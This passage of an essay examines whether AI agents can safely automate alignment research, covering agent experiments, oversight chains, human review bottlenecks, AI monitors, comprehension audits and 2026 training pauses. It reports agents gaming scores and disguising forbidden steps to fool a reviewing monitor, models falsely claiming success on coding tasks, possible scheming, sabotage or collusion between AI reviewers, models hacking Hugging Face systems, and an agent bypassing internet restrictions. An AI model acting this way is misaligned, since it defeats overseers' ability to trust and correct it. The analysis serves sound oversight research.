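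Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours developing an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents found something better on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people 20 percent, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat the results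 as a direct comparison between agents and people.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In April, by contrast, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point had helped a lot.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. Most were unchanged methods that an agent resubmitted to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get past the reviewing model. None of these became a winning method. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might be more difficult to catch.

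The revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes narrower claims than the first and drops "reliably" from the title. The first version said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The second refers only to benchmarks chosen in advance, which allows for human error in choosing them.

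### One stage with a stronger successor

In most of these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones, but a chain of overseers needs weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap about as wide as the average step between record-setting models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap across all ten failures, as measured by Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

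This is the closest any experiment in this field has come to a real stage of the plan, and it took less than three days. But the stage was easy. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and people had chosen the failures and built the audit. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing its score on that kind of audit, whereas production training has to cover much more than ten failures. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they didn't use the newly aligned model to align a third one.

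Chen and colleagues expect later stages to be harder for two reasons unrelated to cheating. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so agents would have no score to raise. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Five agents that each test one method at a time can finish 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If each test took three days, 150 tests would take 90 days, which is longer than the average gap of 11 weeks between Anthropic's best public models. Capability research usually gets feedback sooner, so alignment research could fall behind even if agents were equally good at both.

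### Research with a score and research that needs judgment

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved, as in both Anthropic experiments. In "normal science", which includes most experimental alignment research, they also have to interpret results, but further experiments can test their interpretations. In conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or comparing overall strategies, people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in philosophy or about the future tend to persist.

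Bowkis and colleagues use a related distinction between *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and *fuzzy* ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

An overseer chain needs every kind of research, but the decisive step comes at the end of each stage, when people judge whether to trust a system. No benchmark can settle this, because it depends on what the system would do in situations too dangerous to try. People have to decide how much a test of honesty, or an experiment on a weaker model, reveals about those situations. Both Anthropic experiments automated work that comes before this judgment.

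Anthropic hopes that agents' research on weak-to-strong training will help with alignment work that is harder to evaluate. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in every domain, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate this fuzzier work. But they couldn't use performance gap recovered (PGR) to check whether the training had worked, because PGR requires known correct answers, which fuzzier work lacks.

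### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

According to Bowkis and colleagues, the plan can fail in three ways. A scheming agent might sabotage the research. Agents and people might find no way to align the next agent, but they would know they had failed. Or they might produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The paper is about the third failure, which Bowkis and colleagues argue could occur even if no agent is scheming.

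Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might find AI systems' mistakes harder to spot. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers don't notice, as it did with the shopkeeper's online shop. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments about superintelligent systems may also depend on concepts that people can't understand. Finally, agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

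Current models already produce unreliable work sometimes, though reviewers can still catch many of the errors easily. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

An assessment can also be wrong even when no single study is. Suppose a new model initially seems equally likely to be scheming or safe, and it then passes ten studies. A safe model would pass every study, while a scheming model would pass each one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten studies rest on the same assumption about how models work, that this assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, the model passes every study whether or not it is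 scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, more than 90 times as high. Another hundred studies based on the same assumption would hardly change it.

AI agents doing alignment research are likely to share assumptions because they are often copies of one model. A jump in capability makes this problem worse. For example, if the next agent is the first that can influence its own training to keep its goals from changing, every study that ruled out this ability becomes unreliable at once.

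In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned system.

Scalable oversight might improve the agents' judgment, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough. Debate and amplification assume that people can judge each part of a question and that the answers are easy to recombine. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. The criticism carries some weight because Irving, a co-inventor of debate, is one of the paper's authors.

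The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors by AI systems compared with errors by people. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could measure this. In one, some agents would hide errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers with AI assistance would try to find them.

### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His essay contains the best reply to Bowkis and colleagues, although it came out a year earlier. He would automate experimental research first, because people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Developers would then use a very large amount of this research to improve how people evaluate everything else.

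AI agents could look for a method that lets physicists who don't know string theory judge work in that field. Developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether the physicists could reproduce them with the model's help. They could also test methods on forecasts of events that took place after a model's training data ended, or on philosophical arguments that contain deliberate mistakes. Each test has a known answer, so the agents could measure their progress even though the skill being tested is judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests with completed research projects.

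The method only has to let people recognize research as good as that of top human experts. It doesn't have to work for superintelligent systems right away, because the resulting AI researchers can work on that problem next. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build these researchers without many new concepts, much as someone could build an AI physicist without first making many discoveries in physics.

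Bowkis and colleagues' paper also suggests an answer to this. Experimental work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to decide which behavior to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous reply and which results to report. If reviewers can't tell when these decisions are wrong, the experiments meant to improve their judgment will contain the same mistakes. Success on problems with known answers also doesn't guarantee success on the problem of interest. Carlsmith concedes that the safety argument for the first automated researcher would itself be partly conceptual.

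He also considers what changes if the agents are scheming. They could hold back good ideas, or behave well on every task that people can check in order to mislead people about the tasks they can't check. Developers would then have to rely on evaluating each piece of work on its own merits, to a higher standard than science normally needs. He calls this scary and would first look for a different plan.

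### Whether more capable agents would be enough

Even if developers have a trustworthy automated researcher, they might not give it enough time or resources. Carlsmith counts this among the most serious dangers and says he has no clever solution. He says people have to put in the effort and make the time, if necessary by holding back capability research.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, criticizes the assumption that alignment research will automatically speed up as models become more capable, and so keep pace with the danger. Some forecasters infer from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, which smarter models don't supply by themselves. A developer that waited for that period and then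 released a new model every 11 weeks would have two to four release cycles to build and use that capacity.

Anthropic's experiments are the best reply to the paper. A shortage of research labor does seem to have held back weak-to-strong training, since agents got much further in five days than two people had in seven. More capable agents might also help build benchmarks, audits and other things that institutions need. But the agents in these experiments relied on tests, monitors and computing power that an institution had already provided, and one of their methods produced no clear gain when tried in Anthropic's production system. OpenAI's program is an example that supports the paper. Leike complained about priorities and access to computing power, and a better automated researcher would still have needed priority and computing power.

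## Human review time when AI speeds up research

An institution that uses AI agents for research still needs people to spend time reading the results and deciding whether to trust them. Agents can write code and run experiments faster than people, so if this review doesn't speed up too, it takes up a growing share of the time spent on each stage in an overseer chain.

### A stage with two months of review

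Suppose a stage takes 12 months, of which 2 are human review and 10 are research, training and testing. If AI makes everything except review ten times faster, the 10 months shrink to 1 and the stage takes 3 months, which is only four times faster. To make the whole stage ten times faster, the developer would have to finish it in 1.2 months. That leaves 0.2 months, or about six days, for review.

| Speed of everything except review | Length of the stage, in months | Speed-up of the whole stage | Share of the stage spent on review, in percent |
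|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | None | 17 |
| 2 times faster | 7 | 1.7 times | 29 |
| 10 times faster | 3 | 4 times | 67 |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 | 5.7 times | 95 |
| Instant | 2 | 6 times | 100 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole process can. The Decoder applies the law to Anthropic, reporting that human code review has already become the bottleneck there.

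Faster research also makes it more tempting to cut review. Cutting review from 2 months to 0.2 saves 1.8 months in either case, which is 15 percent of the original stage and 60 percent of the accelerated one.

Factors other than review also slow research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labor would have to become about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. Some checks also have to wait for events. For example, Anthropic says no intelligence can learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

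### Thirty thousand agents and 200 reviewers

Even with a generous schedule, reviewers may have too much to read. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how many AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 30,000 | Anthropic's own figure for August 2026 |
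| Results per agent per day | 1 | Assumed |
| Review time per result | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Reviewers | 200 | Assumed |
| Review time per person per day | 6 hours | Assumed |

Reviewing the agents' results would take 15,000 hours a day, but the reviewers have only 1,200. They read 2,400 results and leave 27,600, or 92 percent, unread. To read everything, the company would need 2,500 reviewers, or its current 200 would have to spend only 2.4 minutes on each result. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, 200 people could keep up if each agent finished a result every 12 or 13 days.

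### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured by the number of *pull requests* they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

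Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a smaller gain, about 1.5-fold, to AI. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests, in percent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
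| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 84 |
| Merged | 91 | 85 |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment.

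The merge rate fell slightly, but He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that the company can safely do without human review. A high merge rate means little once reviewers approve more leniently, and neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody has found. The shopkeeper's flawed online shop would have passed both tests. He and colleagues consider the productivity gain an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

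Open-source code is also getting less attention from reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organizations. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026. But even on these pull requests, the number of comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 46 percent of its early-2024 level. For pull requests with AI use, it fell to 36 percent of that level. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

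### What the laboratories report about themselves

Evidence from frontier laboratories is mostly self-reported. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder's headline put the share above 90 percent. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. None of these figures measures how much of the code people read.

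Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimates are based on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

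OpenAI's figures suggest that people still supervise its agents a lot. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure is also self-reported, and it is hard to interpret because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, an intervention might come from someone who understands the work or from someone who only sees that the output is wrong. A fall in the rate could mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that people are checking less.

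Globaia reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development, mainly by helping researchers. Although METR is outside Anthropic, its estimate relied on the company's internal data and staff interviews.

Some researchers have described having less direct contact with their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

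### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it. It distinguishes *oversight demand*, the amount of oversight the research needs, from *oversight capacity*, the amount people could achieve with the expertise, time and tools they have. The *oversight gap* is the difference between oversight demand and the amount of oversight people actually achieve.

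The distinction between review capacity and the review actually done matters because a company can leave capacity unused. In the example with 30,000 agents, demand is 15,000 hours a day and capacity is 1,200. If managers moved half the reviewers to product work, the gap would grow from 13,800 to 14,400 hours, even though the company employed the same people.

Automation could ease the shortage of human review time in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. AI research might produce better oversight tools, and more capable agents might make fewer errors and so need less review.

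Using AI to speed up research could also widen the gap between how much review is needed and how much people can do. Agents produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. A company might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI did worse at understanding and debugging code. Faster progress also makes oversight more important, since one decision to train a new model could lead to a much larger jump in capability.

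At the company studied by He and colleagues, automated review expanded while people examined a smaller share of the work. Whether the oversight gap widened depends on how many serious faults the AI reviewers caught, which the data don't show. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this directly by recording how many AI-generated results turn out to have defects at each level of oversight. They consider this one of the most laborious of their 14 metrics. A developer would also have to decide in advance what defect rate is too high, and Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics don't include such a threshold.

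### Ten years of progress in one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team, described an extreme case of this problem in the "Superalignment" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warned that AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, as automated researchers compressed a decade or more of machine learning progress into that time.

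He expected several things to change at once. RLHF would go from working well to failing completely. Mistakes would go from embarrassing to potentially catastrophic, so developers might not get a series of small failures to learn from. Early systems might reason in readable English, which helps people catch bad intentions, while later ones would probably use more efficient internal states that nobody can read.

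Aschenbrenner imagined developers who catch a system misbehaving in a test and adjust their training until the behavior disappears. Their AI researchers tell them that the alignment metrics look good. The developers don't fully understand or trust this, but a rival is close behind, so they continue. They run the check but don't have enough time to find out what the result means.

If a decade of ordinary progress consisted of ten 12-month stages, each with a two-month review, the reviews alone would take 20 months. The decade's progress therefore couldn't fit into a year, even if everything else were instant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about human decisions in general. If technology advanced ten times faster while people's thinking didn't, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

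Aschenbrenner was still optimistic that the technical problem could be solved. Like the Superalignment team, he wanted to use the first trustworthy automated AI researchers to work out how to align stronger systems. He forecast a decade of progress in a year, which is far faster than METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. But even a twofold speed-up halves the time for review unless developers protect that time.

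### Review by other AI systems

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that people can keep up only by having AI systems read what they can't. He estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A thousand researchers reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day. People would have to rely on summaries roughly 10,000 times shorter than the agents' output, which would reduce a 90,000-word book to nine words. Growth in computing power alone would raise that ratio to about a million by 2030.

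This overstates how much people need to read, because it counts every false start and intermediate thought, most of which a human scientist would also leave out of a report. But in Lermen's scheme an AI system decides what to leave out, and omitting even one failed test would make its summary shorter and more reassuring. People can rely on its summaries only if they already trust it, and alignment researchers have not yet shown how to build an AI overseer that people can trust.

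Anthropic already uses AI monitors to narrow down what people review. One monitor checks every agent's action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People would then see about one transcript in every one to two million through this process, though staff also read agents' work as part of their jobs.

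How much such a system helps depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose that 1 percent of the 30,000 daily results, or 300, are seriously flawed. If people check a random 8 percent, or 2,400 results, and never miss a flaw, they will find about 24 of the 300. An AI reviewer that catches 90 percent will flag 270, and people can check everything it flags if it raises no more than about 2,100 false alarms. Even an imperfect AI reviewer is therefore far better than none at catching ordinary mistakes. But if the reviewer shares the agents' blind spots, or colludes with them, it could miss all 300 and report no problems. Such false assurance is also why undetected errors in AI-run alignment research are dangerous.

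Using a different model as reviewer reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it. People would also have to keep checking the reviewer, and Lermen expects them to stop once its first few reports turn out to be correct.

### Checking a sample, and checking the people

People can closely check a few randomly chosen results and estimate how often the rest are faulty, without having to trust an AI reviewer. How many they have to check depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on how many results the agents produce.

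Bodkin and colleagues use sampling in their proposal for *comprehension audits*, published in October 2026. These test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it. An audit works as follows:

1. Independent auditors who work inside the laboratory choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They study it before telling the people responsible.
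2. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material just for the audit.
3. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
4. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work.
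5. After a failure, the laboratory pauses development and any release that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's right to release.

Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, code and research process. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that reliably. A review board hears appeals.

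If people fail to understand 25 percent of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10 percent, 90 at 5 percent, and 459 at 1 percent. Seventeen 90-minute audit meetings take less than 26 hours per quarter, not counting preparation.

Audits like these are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous result. If one contribution out of 1,000 contains a hidden fault, 17 random audits have a 1.7 percent chance of even selecting it. Auditors can improve the odds by concentrating on risky work, but only if they know which work is risky. A team can also understand its design perfectly and still overlook a flaw that an agent hid in the code.

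The method depends on auditors who are competent and free to fail the company that gives them access. No laboratory has tried it, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot that has no power to stop development. They recognize that competition could lead laboratories to weaken the audits. Still, this is the only remedy here that tests the people in the chain, who could otherwise approve work they don't understand without anyone noticing.

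### Smaller claims to check

Another approach is to reduce how much a person has to read about each result. In debate, the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. With 30,000 results a day and 200 reviewers, debate would have to narrow each dispute to something a person could settle in 2.4 minutes.

A quick check of one small claim might work for a disputed line of code or a step in a calculation. It is less likely to work for a claim that results from an honesty test are evidence about behavior in situations nobody can try. People also have to trust that the opposing debater can find any flaw and will expose it. If it doesn't, the check will make the whole result look better than it is.

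### Longer cycles and the pauses of 2026

Developers can also give human reviewers more time. This doesn't depend on trusting the AI systems under review, but each developer must trust that rivals won't use the delay to get ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to be willing to take extra time before the next training run, but wrote in 2024 that none had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety.

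In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused part of its training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning in August and a delay to its largest planned run, which began on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

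OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

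Both companies were still producing new models in November. Hong tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that month, though this doesn't show whether OpenAI had lifted every part of its September pause. Anthropic finished training two models between August and October and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so Anthropic's pause evidently allowed most model development to continue.

These pauses show that developers can lengthen a cycle after something goes wrong. But adding two weeks to Anthropic's average interval of 11 weeks between its best public models would lengthen it by only about 18 percent. OpenAI paused in response to incidents, and a fault that nobody notices would not trigger such a pause. An overseer chain needs time for review before anyone knows of a problem. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others that would provide some of this time by requiring a delay before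 a developer may use a new model for AI research.

Industry leaders disagree about who should set the pace. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves. President Trump rejected new rules.

The disagreement matters because careful review can put a developer behind its rivals even when progress remains fast. In the 12-month example, a developer that kept its full two months of review would still finish each stage four times faster than before. But it would complete only two stages in six months, while a rival that cut review to six days would complete five.
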